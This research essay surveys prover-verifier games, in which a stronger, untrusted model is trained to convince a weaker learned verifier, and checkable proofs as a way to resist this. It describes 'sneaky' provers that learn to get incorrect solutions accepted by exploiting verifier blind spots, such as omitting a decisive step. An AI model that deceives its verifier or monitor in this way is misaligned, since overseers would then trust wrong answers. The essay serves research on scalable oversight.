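# Adversarial persuasion of learned verifiers, and whether checkable justifications resist it

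## Background: an untrusted prover and a learned verifier

A prover-verifier game trains two machine-learning models against each other so that one becomes a reliable judge of the other's claims. The prover is the stronger model and is not assumed to be honest. It sends an answer, or a message supporting one, and the verifier, the weaker, trusted model, decides whether to accept it. During training, the verifier is rewarded for being right and the prover for convincing the verifier. Words like "persuade" and "deceive" describe the behaviour that the prover's reward favours and imply nothing about the model's intentions.

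Researchers study such games because AI systems produce work that their users cannot easily check. A smaller model could act as a verifier and do some of the checking, but it learned its judgement from examples, so it has blind spots. Training a stronger model to get its answers accepted will tend to produce answers that exploit those blind spots, whether or not the answers are right. One remedy is to require the stronger model to justify its answers in a form that the verifier can check.

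Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to write solutions to school arithmetic problems for a verifier with 1.5 billion. In one of its two roles, the larger model earned reward for wrong answers that the verifier scored highly. In one problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the model had to find the total. The correct answer is 42 + (3 × 42) = 168. Before this training, the model's wrong solution clumsily reached 168, then added the 42 a second time and finished at 210. After eight rounds, it wrote down 42, then 3 × 42 = 126, and gave 126 as the answer, leaving out the final addition.

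Every step of that solution is true, but it answers a different question, how many books the library lent today. The correct solution that the same model wrote in its honest role, at the same stage of training, makes the case harder. It also gives 42, then 126, and then states 168 without writing out the addition. A verifier that checks both solutions for false steps will find none, so it has to go back to the problem and notice the words "in total". Kim and Lee count the shorter solution as an improvement because it gets to the point, but it leaves out the line that matters to a checker.

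Kim and Lee knew which solutions were wrong because their problems came with ground-truth labels, which are correct answers known in advance. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) also used such labels in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, the OpenAI study on which Kim and Lee build. A program compares the final answer with the known one and marks the whole solution correct or incorrect, so a muddled argument that reaches the right number counts as correct. The labels are available only during training, and the verifier must generalise to be useful later on problems whose answers nobody has. Kirchner and colleagues list this reliance on generalisation among their limitations, since they trained on one dataset of grade-school problems and did not test others.

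The other ingredient is a capability gap between the models. Kirchner and colleagues measured it by pretraining compute, the amount of calculation used in a model's initial training, and tested verifiers with anywhere from one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute to the same amount. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the prover-verifier game, created a gap in one of its tasks by letting the verifier process only part of an image and rely on the prover for advice about where to look. A verifier that has not seen the evidence needs the prover to point to it, but one that has seen everything and still cannot work out the answer needs an argument it can follow.

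### Hard to solve, easy to check

Computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has a precise version of the hope that a weak party can check a strong one. In the subset-sum problem, for example, the task is to decide whether some selection from a list of numbers adds up to a given target. Suppose the numbers are 14, 23, 37, 41, 58, 66, 79 and 92, and the target is 200. Without a clever method, one has to try selections, and there are 256 of them because each of the eight numbers is either in or out. Someone who is given the selection 14, 41, 66, 79 can confirm that the answer is yes with three additions. With a hundred numbers, there are more than 10³⁰ selections, but checking a proposed one takes at most 99 additions. There are better methods than trying every selection, and a computer can solve small cases like the eight-number one immediately, but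 every known method takes impractically long when the list and the numbers in it are both long enough.

If the target is changed to 395, the correct answer is "no". All eight numbers add up to 410, so reaching 395 would mean leaving out numbers that add up to 15, and no selection does. A prover arguing for "yes" can get close by leaving out only the 14, which gives 396, and can add as much confident explanation as it likes. The verifier adds up the numbers, gets 396 and rejects. The explanation has no effect because the decision depends only on the sum and on whether each number comes from the list. The verifier needs to check both. If it added perfectly but never compared the selection with the original list, it would accept a selection that reached 395 by including an invented number, and this flaw would stay hidden until a prover tried that.

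Complexity theorists call a selection of this kind an NP proof, meaning a message of moderate length that a fixed, efficient procedure can check. Goldreich (2025), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, an introduction for general readers, gives the similar example of systems of equations, where finding whole-number solutions is hard but substituting proposed values is easy. He stresses that a proof gets its value from the verification procedure. He also cautions that nobody has proved that checking is fundamentally easier than solving, though most computer scientists believe it is. This is the P versus NP question. A solution is itself a short proof that one exists, but there seems to be no short proof in general that no solution exists. The target of 395 had a quick refutation only because it was so close to the total.

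Anil and colleagues point out that it is easy to pick a suitably limited verifier for problems like subset-sum, since a modest neural network can check one selection but cannot search the enormous space of them. In worked solutions written in English, the arithmetic steps are easy to check, but there is no fixed procedure for checking whether they answer the question, which is where the library solution went wrong. The verifier therefore has to learn its checking rule for these solutions from data.

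### Completeness and soundness

A good proof system is complete and sound. Completeness means that for every true claim, some prover can get the verifier to accept it. Soundness means that no prover can get the verifier to accept a false claim. Neither property is worth much alone, because a verifier can be complete by accepting every claim or sound by rejecting every claim.

Soundness is much harder to establish for a neural network than completeness, because it must hold for all provers, including those nobody has built yet, while completeness requires only that one suitable prover exists.

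Anil and colleagues describe both in terms used for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Recall is the share of true claims that the verifier accepts, and precision is the share of accepted claims that are true. They want perfect recall to be possible (some prover can get the verifier to accept every true claim) and perfect precision to be guaranteed (no prover can get it to accept a false one).

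The translation is exact only if the verifier makes no errors. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Given 500 of each, it accepts 450 true claims and 50 false ones, a precision of 90%. Given 100 true claims and 900 false ones, the same verifier accepts 90 of each, and precision drops to 50%. If a prover also learns which false claims the verifier accepts, or how to make other false claims resemble them, the 10% error rate no longer applies to the claims the verifier receives. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) therefore separates guarantees that hold against every prover strategy from error rates averaged over a distribution of tasks. Checkers built from language models usually come with averaged error rates, and Zhang and colleagues note that such checkers have systematic biases, for instance towards longer answers,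 that a prover could exploit.

Open-ended problems, such as maths problems, complicate the definitions because the prover chooses the answer as well as the argument, whereas in a yes/no problem the claim is given. Kirchner and colleagues define completeness to require that the honest prover always give correct solutions and that the verifier accept them. Kim and Lee object that this conflates correctness with checkability, because a model could fail on some problems and still give correct, checkable proofs on the rest. Their definition requires only that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever it is correct, which seems cleaner for studying checkability.

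They also differ on soundness. Kim and Lee's definition covers every possible incorrect solution. Kirchner and colleagues consider only solutions from provers of the same model family as the honest one, reasoning that the verifier needs to withstand the kind of model people are asking for answers. In their experiments, they relax the requirement further, asking only for a low rate of false acceptances against a limited amount of optimisation.

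### A prover that always argues "yes"

Anil and colleagues train a verifier of this kind on yes/no problems. The verifier earns reward for answering correctly, and the prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if the correct answer is "no".

Let p be the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes" after reading the prover's message. Both models are trained to lower a loss. The prover's loss is always −log p. The verifier's loss is −log p when the correct answer is "yes" and −log(1 − p) when it is "no". On a true claim, the two losses are equal, so any message that lowers one lowers the other. On a false claim, a message that lowers one raises the other. For example, if the verifier assigns 0.9 to a false claim, the prover's loss is about 0.1 and the verifier's is about 2.3; if it assigns 0.1, these values are swapped. The same prover loss therefore trains the prover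 to help the verifier recognise true claims, which affects recall. It also trains the prover to deceive the verifier about false claims, which gives the verifier practice at resisting them and affects precision.

For the subset-sum list, this means the prover always sends its most convincing selection. That selection can be a real solution when the target is 200, but only something like the near miss when the target is 395.

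Because a language model that writes whole solutions isn't arguing for a single claim, Kirchner and colleagues randomly assign the prover a helpful or sneaky role for each problem. The helpful prover is rewarded when the verifier accepts a correct solution, and the sneaky prover is rewarded when it accepts an incorrect one. The verifier then trains on solutions from both.

The prover is trained to deceive because a verifier trained with a cooperative prover may never learn to check proofs. Goldreich (2008) writes in an earlier primer, also called *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, that "If the verifier trusts the prover then no proof is needed." Suppose that a cooperative prover sends a selection of numbers when a solution exists and a blank message when none does. The verifier can reach perfect accuracy by treating any message that is not blank as a code for "accept". Adding up the numbers would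 not improve its score, so training does not teach it to do so. The verifier will then accept a selection sent in support of a false claim. Anil and colleagues found this weakness in verifiers that they had trained cooperatively.

Adversarial training removes this shortcut, because the prover now sends its most convincing message for false claims too. Another shortcut can remain if the prover has a "tell", an incidental feature of its messages that accompanies false claims. A verifier that learns to spot the tell will score well during training without checking anything, but its accuracy depends on the prover keeping the tell. For this reason, Anil and colleagues warn against judging success by the verifier's training accuracy.

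### What each kind of evidence can establish

No experiment can test every prover, so only a mathematical argument can cover them all. The theorems on prover-verifier games show that, under certain rules of play, the right type of equilibrium (a state in which neither side gains by changing its strategy) has both completeness and soundness. These results depend heavily on their assumptions. In the version by Kirchner and colleagues, the prover may be any function from problems to solutions, whereas real language models are a limited subset of these functions, and there is no guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium efficiently. Anil and colleagues caution that a system deployed before it reaches equilibrium could behave unexpectedly. The theorems therefore describe a goal for training but don't establish whether a particular trained network has reached it.

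The frozen-verifier test provides evidence about a particular network. The experimenters stop training the verifier, then either train the prover further or adjust the messages directly to raise the verifier's score as far as possible. The prover's habits can change during this process, so a verifier that relied on them to spot false claims loses its advantage. One accepted falsehood refutes soundness, while a failed attack shows only that this attack, with this much effort, found nothing. Anil and colleagues say that there may still be hard-to-find false proofs that the verifier would accept. Kirchner and colleagues call their own test attacks "far from complete".

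In a training run with language models, Kirchner and colleagues study a somewhat different question: what happens when the prover and verifier both keep improving on realistic material. In each round, they count the training steps a sneaky prover needs before it finds convincing wrong solutions. If the count rises from round to round, deception has become harder. This doesn't show that deception is impossible, and the difficulty may be quite different for an attacker who uses another method.

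It is still unclear whether people can check the solutions. Zhang and colleagues observe that a check that takes an algorithm almost no computation may be hard for a person, who has limited attention and makes slips. They also ran simulations with a second language model as the verifier, but acknowledge that these cannot estimate how reliably a human would carry out the checks. Estimating that requires a trial with human judges. The main trial by Kirchner and colleagues gave each judge 45 seconds per solution, so it measures only hurried judgement of school mathematics. In an earlier pilot, ten people judged the sneaky prover's solutions, seeing the rounds of training in order over a month. If their accuracy changed between rounds, practice or fatigue could explain it as well as any change in the solutions.

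## Theory: which games make a sound verifier the stable outcome

In the yes/no game, the verifier's best rule and the prover's best messages depend on each other, so giving each model a loss doesn't determine where training will end up. Anil and colleagues use game theory to ask which pairs of rules are stable and whether the stable ones are complete and sound. The answer depends mostly on which model commits to its rule first.

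### Strategies and equilibria

A strategy is a complete rule, which for a neural network means a setting of all its weights. The prover's strategy P turns each problem x into a message m. The verifier's strategy V turns each problem and message into probabilities for the possible answers. The two losses of the yes/no game, averaged over all the problems that may come up, are then:

L_V(P, V) = average of −log p(y | x, m)

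L_P(P, V) = average of −log p(1 | x, m)

Here y is the correct answer, 1 means "yes", and p(y | x, m) is the probability the verifier assigns to y after seeing x and m.

A pair of strategies (P*, V*) is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can lower its own loss by changing its strategy alone. That is, P* minimises L_P(P, V*) over all P, and V* minimises L_V(P*, V) over all V. This definition fits games in which the players choose at the same time.

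In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other, the follower, sees it and plays its best reply. If the verifier leads, it chooses the V that minimises L_V(R(V), V), where R(V) is the prover's best reply to V.

In a Nash equilibrium, the verifier evaluates a change to its rule by assuming that the prover's messages will stay the same. As a Stackelberg leader, it accounts for how the prover will change its messages in response.

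### Eight orders of play

In the game, the prover and the verifier each commit to a strategy, and the instance (the particular problem and its correct answer) becomes known. These three events can happen in eight possible orders, since the players can also commit at the same time. The table gives the results Anil and colleagues report for each order, where a protocol means a prover and verifier pair.

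| Order of events | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both players together, instance | Yes | No | The verifier may ignore messages |
| Prover, verifier, instance | No | No | The prover sends nothing informative |
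| Prover, instance, verifier | No | No | The verifier already has the answer |
| Instance, both players together | No | No | The verifier already has the answer |
| Instance, prover, verifier | No | No | The verifier already has the answer |
| Instance, verifier, prover | No | No | The verifier already has the answer |

In the last four rows, the verifier picks its rule after seeing the correct answer. It can choose "always say yes" for a true claim and "always say no" for a false one, which gives it zero loss without reading any message, but the rule is useless on the next problem. Anil and colleagues call this the trivial verifier. This order of play is easy to avoid because a real verifier's weights are set before it sees the problems it will judge, though a network that has memorised its training problems fails in nearly the same way.

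For the other orders, the results of Anil and colleagues depend on the assumption that at least one rule within the verifier's abilities is complete and sound, with no errors and no randomness. For subset-sum, adding up the selection and checking the selection against the list is such a rule. The assumption also limits the game to claims with NP proofs, since Hammond and Adam-Day point out in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) that these are the claims a verifier can check with no risk of accepting a false one.

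Theorem 3 of Anil and colleagues covers the game in which the prover and verifier commit to their strategies simultaneously, before the instance is revealed. In this game, any complete and sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium. The verifier has zero loss, so no other rule can improve on it. The prover can't do better either, because it already gets a "yes" on every true claim and, by soundness, no message would get it one on a false claim.

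There are also bad Nash equilibria. Suppose half of all claims are true, the prover sends noise, and the verifier assigns probability 0.5 to "yes" whatever it receives. Neither gains by changing alone, because the verifier would ignore any proofs the prover sent, and would find only noise if it started examining messages. Both would have to change at once, which is why Anil and colleagues call the failure a coordination problem.

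A verifier that leads can escape this trap because the prover responds to the rule it chooses. If it switches to a rule that checks proofs, the prover will supply valid proofs of true claims, since nothing else will get them accepted, and the verifier's loss will fall to zero. Any flawed rule leaves a positive loss, because either some true claim has no acceptable proof or the prover can get some false claim accepted. Every verifier-leading equilibrium is therefore complete and sound. The converse holds for the same reasons as in Theorem 3, and the two directions together make up Theorem 2.

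Every verifier-leading equilibrium is therefore also a Nash equilibrium. This is not true of games in general, because a leader could often do better by changing its commitment once the follower has moved. Here, the verifier already has zero loss, so no change could improve its result. Anil and colleagues use this fact in training. Calculating how the prover would react to each change in the verifier takes a lot of compute, so they look for a Nash equilibrium and then test whether the resulting verifier also works when it moves first.

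The proof of Theorem 2 has a gap. A perfectly sound verifier assigns probability 0 to false claims, and −log 0 is infinite. If some claims are false and the prover commits to a strategy for all problems at once, its average loss is therefore infinite whatever it does. Sending rubbish in support of true claims is then no worse than sending proofs, so a best reply need not send proofs. Anil and colleagues assume for simplicity that equilibria are unique, which hides this tie.

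The gap closes if the prover sees the instance before it chooses its message, since it then minimises its loss on each true claim separately. It also closes if the verifier never assigns a probability of exactly 0, because all the averages are then finite and proofs are strictly better. Neural networks normally produce probabilities through a function that never reaches 0, so the gap probably matters little in training.

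### When the prover commits first

Anil and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that if the prover leads, being in equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a protocol to be complete and sound. Their proof uses a small example based on the erasure channel, a communication line that sometimes delivers a blank in place of a bit. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the claim to be verified is that the input is 1. The prover has an honest strategy, which sends the input, and an empty one, which always sends a blank. The verifier sees only the prover's message and can mix three rules: accept only if the message is 1, always reject, or always accept.

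If the prover commits to honesty, the verifier's best reply is to accept only on message 1, which gives the verifier zero loss. The prover's loss is then −log₂ 1 = 0 when the input is 1, but −log₂ 0 when the input is 0, so its average loss is infinite. If the prover commits to blanks, the verifier can do no better than to assign 0.5 every time, and the prover's loss is −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit on both inputs. A prover that commits first therefore sends blanks. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the media strategy of swamping the public with disinformation until people can't tell what is true.

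The result depends on the shape of the prover's loss. Let p again be the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes", and replace the prover's −log p with the linear loss 1 − p, while the verifier keeps its logarithmic loss. If the prover is honest, its loss is now 0 on one input and 1 on the other, averaging 0.5. If it sends blanks, its loss is 0.5 on both, so it has no reason to prefer either strategy.

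A leading prover can't change the verifier's average probability. A verifier that knows the prover's strategy and minimises logarithmic loss assigns to each message the share of true claims among those that arrive with it. Averaged over all messages, these probabilities must equal the overall share of true claims, which is 0.5 here. Informative messages only spread them out, towards 0 for some claims and 1 for others. Under a strictly convex loss, such as −log p, spread raises the prover's average loss, because a fall from 0.5 to 0 adds more loss than a rise from 0.5 to 1 removes. Under a linear loss, spread makes no difference. Under a loss that curves the other way, spread lowers the average. With 1 − p², for example, the prover's average loss is 0.5 if it is honest and 0.75 if it sends blanks.

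So Theorem 1 reflects the choice of loss as much as the order of play. Anil and colleagues allow other convex losses but prefer the logarithm because its gradient, the signal that training follows, fades only when a player's loss is already low. With the linear loss, the gradient also fades when the loss is high. If the verifier assigns probability p = 0.01 to "yes", the gradient of −log p with respect to the network's raw output has size 0.99, whereas that of 1 − p has size 0.0099. A prover with the linear loss would therefore get hardly any training signal when its messages were failing badly.

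### A prosecutor who commits first

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies the same order of play in economics. A sender commits to a way of informing a rational receiver. The sender does best by revealing nothing if its payoff is concave in the receiver's belief, and by revealing everything if its payoff is convex. The prover's loss is −log p, so its payoff is log p, which is concave, and its best policy is to reveal nothing.

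Their main example has a different payoff and a more worrying result. A prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must by law report the full outcome. If he doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. If his investigation fully reveals who is guilty, she convicts 30%.

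The prosecutor can get 60% of defendants convicted. He designs an investigation that always implicates a guilty defendant and implicates an innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An implicated defendant is therefore equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge convicts when she is indifferent. She convicts all 60, even though she knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation.

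She makes no errors in reasoning, but she decides only 70 of the 100 cases correctly, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. She would have done just as well by ignoring the prosecutor and acquitting everyone. Being rational keeps her from doing worse than she would with no information, but she still convicts 30 innocent people.

The prosecutor gains by revealing something because the judge must make a decision. His payoff jumps from 0 to 1 when her belief in guilt reaches 50%, so he does best by raising her belief just over that threshold for as many defendants as possible. A prover would have the same incentive with a verifier that must accept or reject. A prover that commits first has no such threshold to aim for if its loss is −log p on the verifier's probabilities.

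The prosecutor's commitment matters because, if he could report guilt whatever the investigation found, he would always do so and the judge would learn to ignore him. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that commitment fixes the meaning of each message and so rules out outcomes in which the receiver ignores them all, like the one in the coordination problem. They also prove that a sender who commits does at least as well as he could under any other form of communication with the same receiver. So in the example, no prosecutor could do better than 60% against a judge who reasons perfectly, but this limit does not apply to a learned verifier with blind spots.

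If the judge instead committed first, to convicting only when no doubt remained, the prosecutor's best choice would be the fully revealing investigation, and she would convict the 30 guilty defendants and nobody else. A human judge would find it hard to keep to that rule when a defendant is 90% likely to be guilty. A neural network's rule can't change while its weights are frozen, so fixing a verifier before the prover responds is a real commitment.

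In some games, the proving side should lead instead of the checking side. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) analyses one in which a prover, Alice, should commit to her strategy before an estimator, Bob. An Alice who always gives correct answers wins against any Bob, so she can safely commit first. The soundness proof has to construct a Bob who doesn't need much more computation than Alice. It does so by playing Alice against herself repeatedly, which works only once her strategy is fixed.

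### What gradient descent finds

An equilibrium is useful in practice only if training can reach it. Anil and colleagues study whether it can in a version of the erasure channel where both players learn by gradient descent, adjusting their probabilities in small steps to lower their own losses. The prover can always send a blank, but it can send message 1 only when the input is 1 and message 0 only when the input is 0, so message 1 is a proof that the prover cannot forge. A small penalty for overconfidence, which they call entropy regularisation, keeps the verifier's probabilities away from 0 and 1.

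Suppose the prover starts by sending a blank half the time on each input, and the penalty strength is 0.05. The formulas in the proof then imply that the verifier's best reply is to assign "yes" a probability of about 0.95 on message 1, 0.05 on message 0 and 0.5 on a blank.

If the prover takes these numbers as given, it should send message 1 more often on true claims, because the verifier trusts it more than a blank. It should send message 0 less often on false claims, because that message reveals that the claim is false. As the prover sends fewer blanks with true claims, a blank increasingly indicates a false claim, and the verifier's probability for it falls. In the end, the prover sends message 1 for every true claim, and the verifier says "yes" only to message 1, apart from the small margin that the penalty imposes. Theorem 4 states that gradient descent reaches this outcome from any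 starting point at which the prover sends every permitted message with some probability. This condition avoids the coordination problem because the verifier always has some examples of message 1 to learn from.

A leading prover also accounts for the verifier's reaction. Each proof it sends makes its blanks less credible. At the same starting point, and in natural logarithms, sending message 1 more often lowers the prover's loss at a rate of 0.65 if the verifier doesn't change, but the blanks' lost credibility raises it at a rate of 0.91. The loss therefore rises at a net rate of 0.26, so the prover sends fewer proofs. It still gains by avoiding message 0. By Theorem 5, it keeps moving away from both messages until it sends only blanks, whatever the learning rates.

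Theorem 4 shows that two learners can find a sound protocol already available to them. This is encouraging but limited. The rules of the channel supply the unforgeable proof, so the theorem doesn't show that a verifier will learn to tell valid proofs from forgeries. Anil and colleagues trained small networks on this task, and the networks found the protocol.

The proof of Theorem 4 also assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, which doesn't suit the recommended game, in which the verifier leads. Hammond and Adam-Day explain that reaching a verifier-leading equilibrium instead requires the prover to adapt quickly, in an inner loop, so that the slower verifier can learn how provers respond to each version of its rule. The full method also adjusts the verifier's updates for the prover's expected reaction, which requires second derivatives that are infeasible to compute for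 a large prover. Anil and colleagues have shown only local convergence to verifier-leading equilibria on the erasure channel, meaning that training settles on the equilibrium if it starts close enough.

### From yes/no claims to whole solutions

Kirchner and colleagues carry the verifier-first result over to provers that write whole solutions. Their verifier gives each solution a convincingness score v between 0 and 1, and its loss is an average over solutions from the helpful and sneaky provers in equal parts. The prover's reward r(v, q) depends on the score and on whether the solution fits the prover's role, helpful or sneaky; q is 1 if it fits and 0 if it doesn't. The reward must meet two conditions:

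- Any solution that fits the role earns more than any solution that doesn't, whatever their scores: r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0).
- Among solutions that fit the role, a higher score earns more: r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂.

A reward of 1 + v for a solution that fits, and 0 otherwise, meets both conditions. A sneaky prover then gets 1.1 for a wrong solution that scores 0.1 and 0 for a correct one that scores 0.95. If the reward for a solution that fits were v instead, it would break the first condition when v is 0. A perfectly sound verifier scores every wrong solution 0, so a sneaky prover would get the same reward for correct solutions as for wrong ones. The verifier would then lose its supply of wrong solutions to train on. Kirchner and colleagues trained with variations on the 1 + v scheme.

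Their Theorem 1 assumes that a prover can be any fixed function from problems to solutions, and that every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution. Under these assumptions, the provers and verifier form a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium if and only if the helpful prover and the verifier are complete and sound. Completeness also requires the helpful prover to solve every problem. Kim and Lee prove a similar theorem for a translator that rewrites another model's solutions and so doesn't have to solve problems itself.

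The straightforward direction is that a complete and sound verifier gives an equilibrium, because no player can gain by changing strategy. The helpful prover already has the highest possible reward, r(1, 1). The sneaky prover gets r(0, 1) and can't improve on it, since every other wrong solution also scores 0 and a correct one wouldn't fit its role. The verifier already has zero loss.

For the other direction, suppose the players are in equilibrium and the verifier's loss is zero. The helpful prover must solve every problem correctly, since otherwise, by the first condition, it could earn more by switching to a correct solution. Its correct solutions must all score 1, or the verifier's loss would be above zero, so the verifier is complete. The verifier is also sound, because if any wrong solution scored above 0, the sneaky prover could gain by submitting it. With zero loss, the sneaky prover's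 current solution to that problem is either wrong and scores 0, or correct and doesn't fit its role, and the new solution beats both.

### Does a verifier with zero loss exist?

The second half of the proof needs the verifier's loss to be zero. Kirchner and colleagues introduce this with the words "We already know", but equilibrium doesn't guarantee it, because a leader picks the best rule available, which may still make mistakes. Kim and Lee give the missing reason in their version of the proof: the possible verifiers include a perfect classifier, which scores every correct solution 1 and every incorrect solution 0.

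This is a strong assumption. Only the final answer decides whether a solution counts as correct, so a perfect classifier would have to recognise the right answer to every problem. It could ignore the reasoning, so there would be little need for a checkable justification. It could also solve the library problem from the introduction without a prover, by scoring the answers 0, 1, 2 and so on until it accepted 168. But Kirchner and colleagues describe their verifier as unable to produce a solution without the prover's help, even with unlimited data.

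The proof also works with a weaker assumption. The verifier's loss counts only the solutions it receives, so rejecting correct solutions in an unfamiliar form need not raise it. The verifier only needs to accept at least one correct solution to each problem and no incorrect ones. If it can implement such a rule, committing to that rule brings the loss to zero, and the rest of the proof holds. Anil and colleagues explicitly make essentially this assumption. With this repair, the theorem shows that a verifier capable of being complete and sound will become so if it leads the game.

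The theorem fails without that assumption. For example, suppose a problem has one correct and one incorrect solution, and the verifier can't tell them apart, so it must give both the same score v. The helpful prover sends the correct solution and the sneaky prover sends the incorrect one. Half the time the verifier's loss is −log v, and half the time it is −log(1 − v), so its best choice is v = 0.5, with a loss of 1 bit. No player can do better, so this is a verifier-leading equilibrium, yet the verifier is neither complete nor sound. A verifier that could check arithmetic but couldn't tell which question the arithmetic answered would have roughly the same problem with the two library solutions.

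Kirchner and colleagues list ways in which their experiments depart from the theorem, but they don't include the verifier's abilities. If a verifier can't reach zero loss, the equilibrium still has some value, because no other rule available to the verifier would have a lower average loss once the provers had adapted to that rule. However, a verifier with a low average loss can still have a serious weakness.

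Suppose there are 100 equally likely problems and the verifier must choose between two rules. Rule A judges 99 of them perfectly, but on the last it can't tell correct from incorrect solutions and scores both 0.5. Rule B scores correct solutions 0.7 and incorrect ones 0.3 on every problem. Rule A's average loss is 0.01 bits and rule B's is about 0.51, so the verifier will choose rule A. Most users would also want rule A for problems drawn at random. But if a prover can steer people towards the one problem rule A can't judge, rule B is safer, because it still scores correct solutions higher than incorrect ones.

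Hammond and Adam-Day call a protocol valid if the greatest chance of rejecting a true claim and the greatest chance of accepting a false one add up to less than 1. They argue that, with average losses, neither validity nor equilibrium implies the other. In their example with four possible inputs, the verifier accepts every true claim and accepts false ones with a probability of at most 5/8, so the protocol is valid. It is not an equilibrium, because the prover can lower its loss by switching to messages that raise the acceptance of one false claim from 3/8 to 5/8. This failure seems mild, since after the switch the verifier still accepts every true claim and its chance of accepting a false one is still at most 5/8.

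The other half of their example is supposed to be an invalid equilibrium, but the strategies as printed are not an equilibrium. On the fourth input, the prover could do better by sending message 1, which every verifier rule in the example accepts. The choice between rules A and B illustrates their concern better. Both rules score solutions to the hard problem as well as they can, but only rule B meets the definition of validity, and training on the average loss favours rule A.

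To fix this, Hammond and Adam-Day replace the average losses with worst-case ones, so the verifier minimises the sum of its largest error on a true claim and its largest error on a false one. They prove that, if a valid protocol exists, the valid protocols are exactly the approximate verifier-leading equilibria of the new game. Validity is a weak requirement, because a verifier that accepts every true claim can accept false ones more than half the time and still meet it.

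Training for the worst case is also hard, because a sample of problems may not include the worst ones. Hammond and Adam-Day show that minimising the average loss on a sample can be enough if the problems are sufficiently regular, but they aren't always. They also propose adding a third player that searches for the true and false claims on which the verifier does worst. That player must be able to produce any problem along with its correct answer, and those answers aren't available yet for problems that nobody can solve.

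## Stronger guarantees: fixed checks, repeated questions and rival provers

In the games described so far, soundness depends on what a neural network learns. For some tasks, people can avoid this by writing the verifier by hand and proving mathematically that it rejects false claims, so that only the prover needs training. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues call a model trained this way self-proving in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024).

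### Proofs for a fixed checker

A self-proving model answers a question and then tries to prove its answer to a checking algorithm. The algorithm's soundness guarantees that, for every question, it accepts a wrong answer from any prover with probability at most some small number s, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and access to the algorithm's code. The model's own guarantee is only an average over questions. Amit and colleagues define the model's verifiability as the share of questions on which the algorithm accepts its answer. If verifiability is 95% and s is 1%, the model must be right on at least 94% of questions.

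The average matters less to a user than the check, which she can run on the one answer she cares about. If the algorithm accepts, she can trust that answer. If it rejects, she learns only that the model failed to prove the answer, and she can ask again or look for a better model.

Amit and colleagues apply this to the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 240 and 46 it is 2. The proof is a pair of whole numbers, here 47 and −9. The checker calculates 47 × 46 − 9 × 240 = 2162 − 2160 = 2 and confirms that 2 divides both 240 and 46. Any number that divides both 240 and 46 must also divide 47 × 46 − 9 × 240, which is 2, so no common divisor can be larger.

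A prover that claims 1 passes the divisibility test but cannot find a suitable pair, because 240 and 46 are both even and adding or subtracting their multiples always gives an even number. A prover that claims 4 can find a pair, because 94 × 46 − 18 × 240 = 4, but 4 does not divide 46. In general, a positive claim that is too small fails the calculation, and one that is too large fails the divisibility test. The soundness error s is therefore zero, however capable or well trained the prover is.

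The only remaining requirement is completeness, meaning that the model has to learn to find the proofs. Amit and colleagues trained a small language model with 6.7 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. When they trained it to give answers alone, it was right 99.8% of the time. They then used "transcript learning", in which the model imitates examples of correct answers followed by valid proofs. It still answered 98.8% of the test pairs correctly, but the checker accepted its proofs for only 60.3% of the pairs and rejected them for the other 38.5%.

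Adding intermediate steps to the training examples closed most of this gap. Euclid's algorithm finds the pair of coefficients by repeated division, and Amit and colleagues inserted its first few steps before the final pair. A model trained on these annotated transcripts proved 96.7% of its answers and was right on 98.6%. The steps help the model find the coefficients, and a simple program removes them before the proof reaches the checker. Errors in these steps can therefore prevent the model from producing a valid proof but can't get a false answer accepted. Models trained this way also proved some answers for which Euclid's algorithm needs more steps than the examples had shown.

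Amit and colleagues also describe a reinforcement learning method that needs no example proofs, because it rewards the model whenever the checker accepts. Training needs no sneaky prover, since a sound checker can't be convinced of a wrong answer. The same reward from a learned verifier would push the model towards wrong answers that look right. The model must already succeed sometimes, because it gets no reward to learn from if all its proofs fail. Their experiments cover only transcript learning, which they prove converges if the training objective is concave (has no false peaks), an assumption that neural networks generally don't satisfy.

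The greatest common divisor is an easy test case. For numbers of this size, Euclid's algorithm takes fewer than 20 divisions, so the checker could find the answer itself. A more serious restriction is that somebody has to define a correct answer precisely enough for an algorithm to check it. The library problem, for example, can't be checked this way until somebody translates "in total" into an equation.

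### Machine-checked mathematics

Formal proof checkers make it possible to verify much of mathematics with a fixed check. In Lean, a widely used checker, both the theorem and its proof are written as computer code, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten open problems, produced by an internal version of its Astra model. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the manuscript was 249 pages long and that the Lean code never used "sorry", the keyword that lets an author leave a step unproved.

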